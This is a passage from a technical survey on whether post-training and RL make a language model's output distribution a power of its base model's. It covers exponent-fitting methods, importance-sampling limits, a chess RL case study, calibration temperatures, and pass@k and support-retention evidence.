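In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fit the exponent in the opposite direction, by flattening the tuned model to match the base. To correct the tuned model's overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, they divide its scores for the options by a temperature τ and choose the τ that minimises the KL divergence from the base model's distribution to the result. If the tuned model is an exact power of the base, τ equals α.

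With B and C swapped, this method gives a τ of 2.69, twice the 1.34 from the KL fit in the usual direction. No power of p matches q well after the reordering, so the usual fit gives a mild exponent. In the opposite direction, the tuned model is confident in an order that the base does not share, so flattening it heavily reduces the mismatch. Luo and colleagues saw this on two subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When they fitted τ only to questions on which the two models gave the highest probability to different answers, τ became very large. They improved their calibration by leaving those questions out. A test of the power claim must keep them, because each one is a reversal that no positive exponent can produce.

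Matching entropy is even less informative. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) compares models fine-tuned by different methods and checks whether one does better only because it is sharper. For two of the methods, it multiplies the scores before the softmax, the step that turns scores into next-token probabilities, by the number that makes the average entropy equal that of a third method (1.081 and 1.099). This is a sensible control for sharpness, but entropy doesn't depend on which tokens are the likely ones. In the four-answer example, swapping B and C leaves the entropy unchanged, so matching entropy would give an exponent of exactly 2 and would not reveal the swap.

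### Estimating Z for long outputs

With four answers, Z(α) is a sum of four terms, but for whole solutions a researcher has to estimate it from samples. Talwar and colleagues did not need log Z to train at a fixed exponent. Estimating α does require it, because the researcher has to compare exponents, and each has its own log Z.

The obvious approach is to rewrite the sum as an average over the base model's own outputs:

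Z(α) = Σ p(y)^α = E_p[p(y)^(α−1)]

Each sampled output is weighted by p^(α−1), whose logarithm is (α − 1) log p. If log p has a standard deviation of 10 nats, the log-weights have a standard deviation of 5 nats at α = 1.5 and 30 nats at α = 4. A few of the most likely samples then account for nearly all of the average.

This is importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from the target distribution to the sampled one. Here that number is roughly exp(KL(p_α ‖ p)). This divergence is the explained part of the KL split, so more sharpening requires more samples to measure.

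If log p roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the divergence is (α − 1)²σ²/2. The table shows about how many base samples this implies for each prompt.

| α | Long outputs, σ = 10 nats | Short outputs, σ = 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 90 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 270,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 × 10²¹ | 7 |

These are orders of magnitude, and a precise estimate needs more samples than the table gives.

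Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that with too few samples, the estimate of Z will probably be too low. A low estimate of log Z makes KL(q ‖ p_α) look smaller than it is, which exaggerates how well the power fits, and it also pushes the estimated exponent up. The estimated average log-likelihood under p_α cannot exceed the log-likelihood of the likeliest base sample. If base log-likelihoods have a mean of −120 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 1,000 samples will be around −88. A true power with α = 1.4 has an average of about −80, which no weighting of those samples can reach, so the search for α* would keep increasing α without limit.

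Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the sample variance of the weights is an unreliable check, because it comes from the same samples that may have missed the important outputs. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests calculating an effective sample size as the number of samples divided by the exponential of the KL divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights. If two samples out of 1,000 share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 2.

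As with the power samplers, a high effective sample size does not guarantee an accurate estimate. In the earlier case of e^120 long solutions and one short reply, a thousand base samples would probably miss the short reply. The effective sample size would then be 1,000, the maximum, but at α = 4 the estimate of log Z would be −360, when the true value is −40.

Sampling from the tuned model q can work better, using Z(α) = E_q[p(y)^α / q(y)]. If q is exactly a power of p with exponent α, this ratio equals Z(α) for every output, so one sample is enough. The spread of α log p − log q across samples therefore tests the claim. Z(α) is easy to estimate this way only when q is close to the power. If α log p − log q follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 nats, the estimate again needs something like 270,000 samples.

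For exponents close to 1, a shortcut avoids Z. Under the bell-curve approximation, raising α by a small amount raises the average log-likelihood by that amount times the variance, so

α* ≈ 1 + (average log p of tuned outputs − average log p of base outputs) / σ²

If tuned outputs average −110 and base outputs average −120, with σ = 10, the exponent is about 1.1. With 100 samples from each model, the standard error is about 0.014. The formula gives the exponent but not the explained share, and it is unreliable when the tuned average is several standard deviations above the base average.

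Fitting a token-level temperature is much easier, because each normaliser sums only over the vocabulary. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) scores an output at a range of temperatures and picks the one that makes it most likely. It proves that the likelihood has a single peak, so the search is simple. But the result describes a model sampled at a lower temperature, which is not a power of the whole-sequence distribution. It is useful mainly for testing whether lower-temperature sampling or the power comes closer to the tuned model.

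### Which outputs go into the regression

Regression avoids the problem of Z, but the slope depends on how the researcher chose the outputs. In the four-answer example, the slope is 1.68 when each answer has the same weight. A large sample with repeats kept would give a slope of 1.63 if drawn from the base model, but only 1.04 if drawn from the tuned model. About 93% of the tuned model's sample would be A and C, and the slope between those two answers is 0.85.

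The low slope is a selection effect. An answer unlikely under the base model, like C, appears often in the tuned model's samples only if training raised its probability. B had a higher base probability, but training lowered it, so it rarely appears. The sample therefore over-represents outputs with high log q, the regression's dependent variable.

For long text, the size and direction of this bias depend on the residual, the part of log q that the power does not account for. If the residual has the same distribution at every level of log p, a sample from either model alone gives the right slope, but pooling the two samples does not. Relative to the base model, the tuned model multiplies an output's probability by p^(α−1) and by the exponential of the residual, so its samples have higher residuals on average. When the residuals are normally distributed, the difference in average residual between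 the two samples equals the variance of the residual.

Suppose α is 1.1, log p has a standard deviation of 10 nats, and the residual has a standard deviation of 5 nats. The tuned outputs then average 10 nats higher than the base outputs in log p and 36 nats higher in log q, with 11 of the 36 coming from the power and 25 from the residual. A line fitted to the pooled samples is affected by this gap between the two groups, so its slope is about 1.6 instead of 1.1. If the true exponent were 0.9, the same calculation would give 0.4. Pooling thus exaggerates the exponent's distance from 1.

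It is safer to run the regression on base samples, because choosing outputs by log p does not favour high or low residuals at a given log p. Outputs from a third source also work if they are selected without using either model's scores, and they may include text that the base model rarely generates. The KL fit can use tuned samples without this problem because it is defined with an average over q.

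Random errors in log p also lower the estimated slope, since the regression divides by a variance that includes them. If the true values of log p have a standard deviation of 10 nats, errors with a standard deviation of 4 nats would make an exponent of 1.1 come out as about 0.95.

### Workable designs

The cleanest design uses prompts with a small set of answers that a researcher can list in full. Z can then be summed exactly, without sampling that could bias the regression. The list can omit other outputs the model could write, because if q is an exact power of p, restricting both models to any set of complete outputs and renormalising leaves the exponent unchanged. Shen and colleagues could apply both estimators to chess because the legal moves in a position are few enough to list.

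Multiple-choice questions are the obvious test case for language models, but the base and post-trained models may format their answers differently. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found that pretrained models seldom begin a reply with a bare letter, whereas chat models tend to. It splits the probability of a reply into the probability of its format and the probability of the answer given that format. When the expected reply is "(A)", much of the difference in format is in the probability of the opening bracket, so a researcher can supply the bracket and compare the probabilities of the letters after it.

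The same work shows that training can change the answer format and the choice of letter separately. In a small experiment, training only the format left the model's confidence in its answers close to the pretrained model's, while training the choice of letter made it overconfident, even on unrelated questions. An exponent fitted only to the letters would miss the change in format.

A strict test should treat each option as a complete output, including the closing bracket and end marker. Otherwise, a letter's probability is a sum over everything the model might write after it. Reasoning before the answer causes the same problem, because many solutions lead to each letter. The prompt should therefore ask for the answer directly, or both models should receive the same written reasoning. With four options, each question gives three independent numbers, and fitting the exponent uses one of them.

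Short free-text answers are the next best choice. With a spread of 2 nats, a few dozen base samples may be enough to estimate Z at α = 2, but α = 3 would take thousands. Sampling the same answers repeatedly also shows which likely outputs an earlier sample missed.

For long solutions, it is more practical to compare pairs of outputs to the same prompt, because Z cancels. The same cancellation lets the MCMC samplers decide whether to accept a revised draft without computing Z. The researcher computes the slope for many pairs and checks how much the slopes vary. In the four-answer example, the six slopes are −2, 0.85, 1.23, 2, 3.26 and 4.71, whereas an exact square would give 2 every time. Pairs with nearly equal log p give unreliable slopes, because dividing by a small difference magnifies errors. They are still useful as a separate check, because their log q values must also be nearly equal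 if q is a power of p. Pairs are enough to calculate a slope and an R², but the explained share also requires Z.

Each of these designs can use one exponent for all prompts or a separate one for each. The strict claim requires a single exponent, but there are reasons to expect variation. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration* notes that the best temperature may differ vastly between tasks, and Luo and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each MMLU subject.

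The KL split shows how much the variation matters. Dymetman proves that the split also holds when another member of the family takes the place of the base. Let ᾱ be the best single exponent for all the prompts and α_x the best exponent for prompt x. Averaging over prompts then gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(p_ᾱ ‖ p) + KL(p_α_x ‖ p_ᾱ) + KL(q ‖ p_α_x)

The terms on the right are the change that one exponent explains, the further change that a separate exponent for each prompt explains, and the change that no power explains. For example, suppose two prompts both have the base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and training leaves one distribution unchanged and squares the other. The best single exponent is 1.39, which explains 43% of the average divergence. Separate exponents explain the other 57%, so the last term is zero.

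Separate exponents for each prompt always fit the data used to estimate them at least as well as a single exponent does, partly because they also fit the noise. With only two sampled outputs per prompt, a separate exponent fits perfectly regardless of what training did. A fair comparison estimates each prompt's exponent from half of its outputs and measures the fit on the other half. The researcher can fit a single exponent on some prompts and test it on others, preferably including some from a different task.

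The result also depends on how prompts are weighted. Averaging KL divergences gives more weight to prompts with long outputs, since their divergences are larger in nats. A pooled regression gives more weight to prompts with many outputs or a wide spread of log p. Reporting the distribution of exponents and fits across prompts, alongside the pooled values, shows whether a few prompts determine the result.

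## What exponents have been measured, and how well do they fit?

The most direct measurement found comes from a chess study by Shen and colleagues, who fitted both a KL exponent and a regression slope at several points during RL. For ordinary text, non-exhaustive literature searches up to October 2026 found no exponent fitted to a model's complete outputs before and after post-training. Several studies come close by matching temperatures, entropies or success rates.

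### A chess model before and after RL

The model has 50 million parameters and learned from 4.6 billion tokens of human games. It writes each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and any special event such as check. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to write a reasoning trace before it moves. The trace lists possible continuations of the game in the same move tokens, with no natural language. During RL with GRPO, the model received a reward of 1 for playing a puzzle's whole solution correctly and 0 otherwise.

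Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of each legal move by sampling 128 traces per puzzle from each model and averaging the move probabilities computed after each trace. They weighted every position equally when fitting a single exponent.

Their explained share uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of two distributions' KL divergences from their average. To get the share, they divide the RL model's divergence from the fitted power by its divergence from the fine-tuned model, then subtract the result from 1. The share is 1 if the RL model is an exact power, and 0 or slightly below if the fitted power is no closer to the RL model than the unchanged fine-tuned model is.

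| Comparison | KL exponent α* | Explained share | Slope β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained to fine-tuned | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned to RL step 50 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned to RL step 100 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned to RL step 250 | 1.27 | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned to RL step 500 | 1.27 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned to RL step 750 | 1.35 | 0.17 | 1.13 | 0.56 |

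Both exponents drift upwards, so RL did sharpen the choice of moves on average. But even at step 750, the best single exponent accounts for only 17% of the change.

R² falls while the explained share rises because they measure different things. R² measures how well the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities predict the RL model's, including whatever training left unchanged. If RL had not changed the model at all, R² would be 1, apart from sampling error. The explained share measures only the change, so an R² of 0.56 doesn't mean that sharpening explains 56% of what RL did.

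The two estimates at step 750, 1.35 and 1.13, can differ because the regression counts every legal move equally, including many that neither model would play. Sampling error may also lower the slope, because 128 traces can miss a rare trace that leads to an unusual move. Fitting the fine-tuned model to itself with two separate sets of 128 traces would show how much of the scatter is noise.

Dividing the slope β by the square root of R² gives the spread of the RL model's centred log-probabilities relative to the fine-tuned model's. At step 750, this ratio is 1.51, so the log-probabilities of the legal moves have become about 50% more spread out, but the part proportional to the fine-tuned model's centred log-probabilities has grown by only 13%.

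The same calculation suggests that supervised fine-tuning flattened the distribution much less than its exponent of 0.57 implies. The spread ratio is 0.95, so the log-probabilities are almost as spread out as before. The exponent is low mainly because the two models favour different moves. Reversing the regression would give a slope of R²/β, or 0.67, which would make the pretrained model look like a flattened version of the fine-tuned one. The explained share is about zero, so no power describes this stage, as expected from training on examples. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers scored the pretrained model's moves directly, without a trace.

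### One exponent or one for each position?

The strict claim requires the same exponent at every position, but the exponents fitted to individual positions vary widely. At step 50, their median is 1.12, and the middle half lie between 0.91 and 1.41. By step 750, the median is 1.72, and the middle half lie between 1.14 and 2.81. Part of this spread must be estimation error, but the spread more than tripled during training while the number of traces stayed the same.

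The median is higher than the global exponent because a few positions where training went against the fine-tuned model's preference can lower the global one. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in each of ten positions. RL squares this distribution in nine of them and swaps the two probabilities in the tenth. The median exponent is 2, but the best single exponent is 1.35 (the match with the chess result is a coincidence). A larger exponent would give too little probability to the move that the RL model prefers in the tenth position, and the KL criterion penalises this heavily. By the exact KL split, the single exponent explains 10% of the change, even though RL exactly squared the distribution in nine of the ten positions.

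Separate exponents fit much better. At step 750, the median explained share is 0.49, compared with 0.17 for the global exponent. For the middle half of positions, the share ranges from 0.08 to 0.93, so a power explains almost all of the change at some positions and hardly any at others.

Some of the good fits are nearly automatic, because when only two moves have any real probability, some exponent fits any change that keeps their order. The average entropy of the move choice fell from 1.370 to 0.705 nats during RL, which is equivalent to going from about four equally likely moves to two. A high explained share is more informative in positions with several plausible moves, which are more common in the harder puzzles, where entropy stayed higher.

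### Which moves gained probability

Shen and colleagues also tracked the correct move in each puzzle, across five levels of difficulty. In their first category, the correct move was already among the fine-tuned model's top three and gained probability. This was the main pattern on easy puzzles. In the second, which they call tail discovery, the correct move started outside the top three with a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three. In the third, the correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model had originally ranked first gained probability. The second and third categories became more common as the puzzles got harder.

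A power with an exponent above 1 always raises the probability of the most likely move, whether that move is right or wrong, so it can account for the third pattern and much of the first. It never changes the order of the moves, so it cannot account for tail discovery or for the cases, which the researchers classify separately, in which a correct move dropped out of the top three.

On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many candidates but left the correct move's probability low. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most likely, while one wrong move kept substantial probability.

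### Moves are sums over traces

These results are strong evidence that RL did not raise the *move* probabilities to a power. But the strict claim is about complete outputs, which here include the reasoning trace. Shen and colleagues summed the probabilities of all traces leading to a move before fitting the exponent, and the power of a sum is not the sum of the powers.

Suppose a model reaches answer A through one trace with probability 0.4 and answer B through six traces with probability 0.1 each. With α = 2, squaring the probability of each complete output gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. Squaring each answer's total probability instead leaves A at 0.16 but gives B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36.

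| Answer | Base total | Power of complete outputs | Power of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one trace | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B, six traces | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

An exact square of the base has reversed the order of the answers, as in the earlier two-token example. A researcher who saw only the totals would measure a slope of −2.4 between the two answers. The KL search would return zero, the lowest exponent that Shen and colleagues allowed.

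In general, let P(a) be the total base probability of answer a, and p(r | a) the share of that total that comes from trace r. Under a power of complete outputs, the total weight of a is

Σ_r [P(a) p(r | a)]^α = P(a)^α Σ_r p(r | a)^α

The last sum measures how concentrated the traces behind an answer are. It is 1 for A, which has one trace, and 1/6 for B, which has six equally likely traces. The totals would follow a power with the same exponent only if this sum were the same for every answer. The lookahead factor for single tokens has the same form. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* confirmed its effect in an artificial distribution with 64 possible next tokens, where both sides of the comparison can be computed exactly. For exponents from 1.1 to 8, the gap in log-odds between the power and token-level temperature matched the difference in how concentrated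 the continuations were.

A chess model that was an exact power of its base could therefore show varying exponents, a poor fit and even tail discovery if the correct move depended on a few relatively likely traces. Conversely, the total probabilities of the moves could follow a power perfectly even though the model was not a power of its base, if training had reshuffled probability among the traces behind each move.

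The entropy of the move choice fell by almost half, but the average entropy of the trace tokens fell only from 0.536 to 0.492 nats. If every token were an independent choice between the same two options, this fall in trace entropy would correspond to an exponent of about 1.2. Real traces don't fit that assumption, but the figure suggests that any common exponent for complete outputs was small.

The chess models are public, so a stricter test is possible. A researcher could sample complete traces with their moves, score each under the fine-tuned and RL models, and compare the slopes for pairs of outputs to the same puzzle. The result would still cover only one 50-million-parameter model with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, tested on puzzles that each have one best move. A language model can usually write a correct solution in very many ways.

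### Temperatures that repair calibration

Karan and Du used an exponent of 4 as a setting for their sampler, but other values can work better for other purposes. Talwar and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a power with α = 1.5 improved its pass@k on mathematics problems, while larger exponents lowered it.

An older paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to a measurement. It studied whether models are calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers they give a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Anthropic's pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but versions trained with RL from human feedback to be helpful and harmless were not. Dividing the trained models' scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired their calibration in three evaluations.

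We would expect this if training had raised the probabilities of the answer letters to the power 2.5. A temperature of 2.5 would then restore the pretrained model's probabilities exactly, and therefore its calibration. One temperature worked for all three evaluations, which also gives the power claim some support. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar match for gender bias, where the trained models scored much like a pretrained model at a lower temperature.

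But Kadavath and colleagues judged the temperature by how well confidence matched accuracy, and did not compare the two models' answers. Two calibrated models can assign very different probabilities. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that gives every letter 25% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always gives the correct letter 100%. The result is therefore little evidence that training kept the pretrained model's ranking of the letters, and no evidence about longer outputs. They describe it as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

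Later studies suggest that a single temperature is often inadequate. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, the change in confidence depended on the training stage. One version of Llama became more confident during both supervised fine-tuning and RL. A version of Mistral stayed equally confident during fine-tuning, then became much more confident during DPO. An exponent fitted between the pretrained and final models would combine these stages.

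Xie, Chen and colleagues developed a method that predicts a separate temperature for every token, because RL from human feedback affects calibration to varying degrees (*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, 2024). The method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a temperature fitted to one dataset generally transfers poorly to others. This variation is only indirect evidence against a single exponent, because the best temperature also depends on how well calibrated the pretrained model was on each dataset.

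*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether changing the starting model's temperature can do what fine-tuning does. It tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts and compared the results with two fine-tuned versions of each model. For ten of the twelve models, the starting model was further from the intended distribution than both fine-tuned versions, even with the best temperature chosen separately for each prompt. This is evidence against token-level temperature as a substitute for this kind of fine-tuning, which trains the model toward a target distribution. There is no particular reason to expect such training to produce a power of the base distribution.

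The KL fit is practical on ordinary text, at least for single tokens. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used it to study simulated hardware faults. For each of 81 fault rates, it fitted one temperature to the next-token distributions in 256 contexts and split the change exactly into a part that the temperature explained and a remainder. Applying the same procedure to a base model and its RL-trained version would give an exponent for single tokens, not for complete outputs.

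### Matching the entropy of an RL-trained model

Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explains why RL-trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both have many attempts. They sampled from Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.6 and raised the temperature of its GRPO-trained version until the two had about the same output entropy. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47 nats.

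The ratio of the two temperatures implies an exponent. If GRPO had simply raised every next-token distribution to a power α, the trained model at temperature 0.9 would be identical to the base model at temperature 0.9/α. Matching the base model at 0.6 requires α = 1.5. The two models would then have the same pass@k for every k, apart from sampling error.

Raising the trained model's temperature slightly improved its pass@k, but it still fell short of the base model's. Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the gap. Their result is evidence against a single token-level exponent for the whole model, so the value of 1.5 is only a rough summary of how much more concentrated the model's choices had become.

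The comparison does not settle the strict claim. Even an exact power of the base distribution could fail the matched-entropy test, because no temperature setting can undo the lookahead factor.

### Slopes of success rates

The closest thing to a fitted exponent for long mathematical solutions uses only the success rate on each problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compares the chance that one attempt is correct before and after RLVR. If this chance is P for the base model and Q for the trained one, the log-odds of success are log[P/(1 − P)] before training and log[Q/(1 − Q)] after.

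If RLVR raised the total probabilities of right and wrong answers to the power α, it would multiply the log-odds of success by α. With α above 1, the success rate would fall on every problem where the base model's rate was under 50%. At the optimum for a correctness reward, the log-odds would instead rise by 1/β on every problem, so a plot of the new log-odds against the old would have a slope of 1.

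Yang found that no single curve fits. For example, the base model, which had already been fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning, solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The results were nearly the same in each half of the attempts, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Yang therefore fitted a model in which problems with the same base success rate can have different success rates after post-training. In this fit, the slope of the average relation was below 1 for every pair of models. Hard problems improved on average, whereas a power of the totals predicts that they get worse.

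The size of the shift is less certain, because it depends on how long the models may write. When Yang raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the estimated upward shift in log-odds for ProRL fell from 3.27 to 2.56. At the lower limit, the base model ran out of tokens more often than the trained one, and the grader counted unfinished answers as wrong. Yang also used top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so the success rates do not come from the models' full distributions.

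Like the chess exponents, these slopes describe summed probabilities. If post-training raises the probabilities of complete outputs to the power α, the new log-odds of success equal α times the old ones plus a term that differs between problems. This term compares how concentrated the probability is among correct solutions and among wrong ones. To explain the split between the two equally hard AIME problems, it would have to differ by about 5 nats or more, which is not much for solutions that run to thousands of tokens. Yang's results are therefore strong evidence against a power of the success rates, but a power of the probabilities of complete solutions could still produce them.

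## Does the trained model produce outputs that the base model could not?

If the question is taken literally, the answer is almost always no, because the softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability. A test of which outputs the base model could produce therefore needs a cut-off, either a minimum probability or a number of samples.

Even with a cut-off, testing individual texts doesn't work for long outputs. A solution with a log-likelihood of −120 nats would not turn up twice in any feasible number of samples, even from the model that generated it. Researchers therefore test whether a model reaches a correct answer within k attempts. The strict claim is about complete outputs, so these results are only indirect evidence for or against it.

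### How many samples are enough?

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the average of this over the questions in a benchmark. To estimate it for one question, researchers usually draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong.

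If the probability of success is 0.001 per attempt, it takes 2,995 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In general, it takes about 3/p attempts for a small success probability p. Failures alone can't show that the success probability is zero. After 64 attempts without a success, it could still be as high as 4.6% (at 95% confidence). After 256 failures the limit is 1.2%, and after 8,192 it is 0.037%.

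Chance also creates apparent gains and losses. Suppose two identical models, one labelled "tuned" and the other "base", each answer a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts on average. With 256 attempts, each has a 23% chance of solving it at least once, so there is a 17.5% chance that only the "tuned" model solves it and the same chance that only the "base" model does. Because these accidental gains and losses are equally likely, an imbalance between gains and losses is better evidence of a real difference than the number of either.

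### What a power predicts

Suppose a question has three possible answers, each consisting of a single output. The base model assigns probability 0.6 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to the correct one and 0.1 to another wrong one. Raising this distribution to the power α = 4 and renormalizing changes the probabilities to about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.0007. Pass@16 falls from above 0.99 to 0.62. A model that is an exact power of its base can therefore miss answers that the base finds easily, whenever a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one.

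Raising the base distribution to a power also limits how much probability an answer can gain when another answer starts out more likely. With an exponent of 1 or more, the ratio of a less likely answer's probability to a more likely answer's cannot increase. So if the correct answer has probability p_c and a wrong answer has a higher probability p_w, the tuned model's probability for the correct answer can't exceed p_c / (p_c + p_w). This limit is 0.33 in the example. If the correct answer had started at 0.1, the limit would be 0.14, so a rise to 0.5 would rule out sharpening by a power. An exponent below 1 could raise a rare answer's probability further, but never above that of the more likely answer.

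This inference is much weaker when many outputs lead to the same answer. Suppose that only one solution gives the correct answer, with probability 0.01, and that 990 wrong solutions have probability 0.001 each. With α = 4, the probability of the correct answer rises from 1% to 91%, because its solution was ten times as likely as any wrong one. A large gain on a hard question is therefore compatible with an exact power if the correct solutions are individually more likely than the wrong ones. To check this, a researcher would have to compute the base model's probabilities for complete solutions, both correct and wrong.

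A reward for correctness leads to a different prediction. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove that the ideal reward tilt can't lower pass@k for any k, because it multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, which is at least 1. A drop in pass@k after training is therefore evidence against the ideal tilt. A gain is not, because the tilt can make a question look newly solvable. With β = 0.1, for example, it raises a success rate of 0.0001 to 0.69 without changing the relative probabilities of the correct solutions.

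### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues made the best-known comparison of pass@k. They tested base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and their RLVR-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar tests in programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR-trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

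Two questions are enough to produce such a crossover. Suppose the base model answers each correctly 20% of the time, while the tuned model answers the first correctly 80% of the time and the second never. The tuned model leads by 40% to 20% with one attempt per question, but the base model leads by 97% to 50% with 16. A power of the base distribution could produce this result if the base model's most likely answer was correct for the first question and wrong for the second.

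The changes on individual questions are consistent with this. Training raised the success rate on many Minerva questions towards 100%, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the tuned model solved. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

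A KL penalty did not protect coverage, the share of questions solved at least once. A penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 raised coverage slightly, but the base model's was still higher at large k.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was clearly above the base model's at every k, which shows that the test can detect an expansion when training brings in outside solutions. But pass@k cannot confirm their conclusion that the base models already contain the RLVR-trained models' reasoning paths, because a base model can reach the same answer by a different path.

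### Questions kept, lost and gained

An average can hide changes in opposite directions, so Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions it solves at least once within a given number of samples. Support is preserved on a question if both models solve it, lost if only the base model does, and gained if only the tuned model does. The retention rate is the share of the base model's solved questions that the tuned model also solves.

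The first six models below had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at each question in other subjects. OLMo-2 had 256 attempts per question and answered only mathematics questions. Several of the starting models had already been fine-tuned.

| Tuned model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 0.94 |
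| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 0.93 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.98 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 0.97 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 0.88 |

Losses exceed gains for every model. The imbalance is far too large to be due to chance for the ProRL models, but two equally capable models could easily produce Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains. Retention rates are high, and there was little room for gains because the base models already solved most of the questions.

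The losses seem to come from the training method, not from further training in general. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on example solutions and trained another on the same dataset with DAPO, the GRPO variant without a KL penalty. With 256 attempts on Minerva, the base model solved 63% of the questions, the fine-tuned version 67% and the DAPO version 55%. With one attempt, the DAPO version solved 41% and the fine-tuned version 36%. Gains can also disappear as training continues. In another DAPO run, the model had gained 13 questions on OlympiadBench and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

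Wu and colleagues tested whether correct solutions had become less likely under ProRL for questions it could no longer solve. They measured the perplexity of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under the base model and ProRL. On AIME 2024 questions that only the base model solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under ProRL. On questions that neither model solved, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91. Log-probability per token therefore fell by about 0.22 nats for the more likely solutions and 0.53 nats for the less likely ones. A power of the base distribution with α above 1 also predicts a larger drop for less likely solutions.

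On the OlympiadBench questions that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions fell from 1.65 to 1.38. This drop is consistent with the trained model being a power of the base distribution, because each question has its own normaliser. The evidence is also weak because the first ProRL version gained only three questions on that benchmark, and Wu and colleagues had grouped the questions by which model succeeded.

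Counting solved questions doesn't show how varied the solutions are. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the models' final answers and the average entropy of their next-token distributions. For DAPO-32B, answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61 nats, but token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and the average answer grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens. Multiplying token entropy by length roughly estimates the entropy of whole outputs, which rises from about 260 to 1,450 nats. The samples were drawn at a lowered temperature, which makes the estimate less exact, but the increase is more than fivefold. Raising a distribution to a power above 1 always lowers the entropy of whole outputs, unless they were all equally likely. So this model's final answers seem to have become less varied, while its probability spread over many more ways of writing them.

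### The case for new solvable problems

In ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), published in 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues made the best-known attempt to show that RL can expand what a model solves. They used a long GRPO run with a KL penalty to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They periodically reset the penalty's reference to the current model, so the penalty no longer limited the total distance from the original base.

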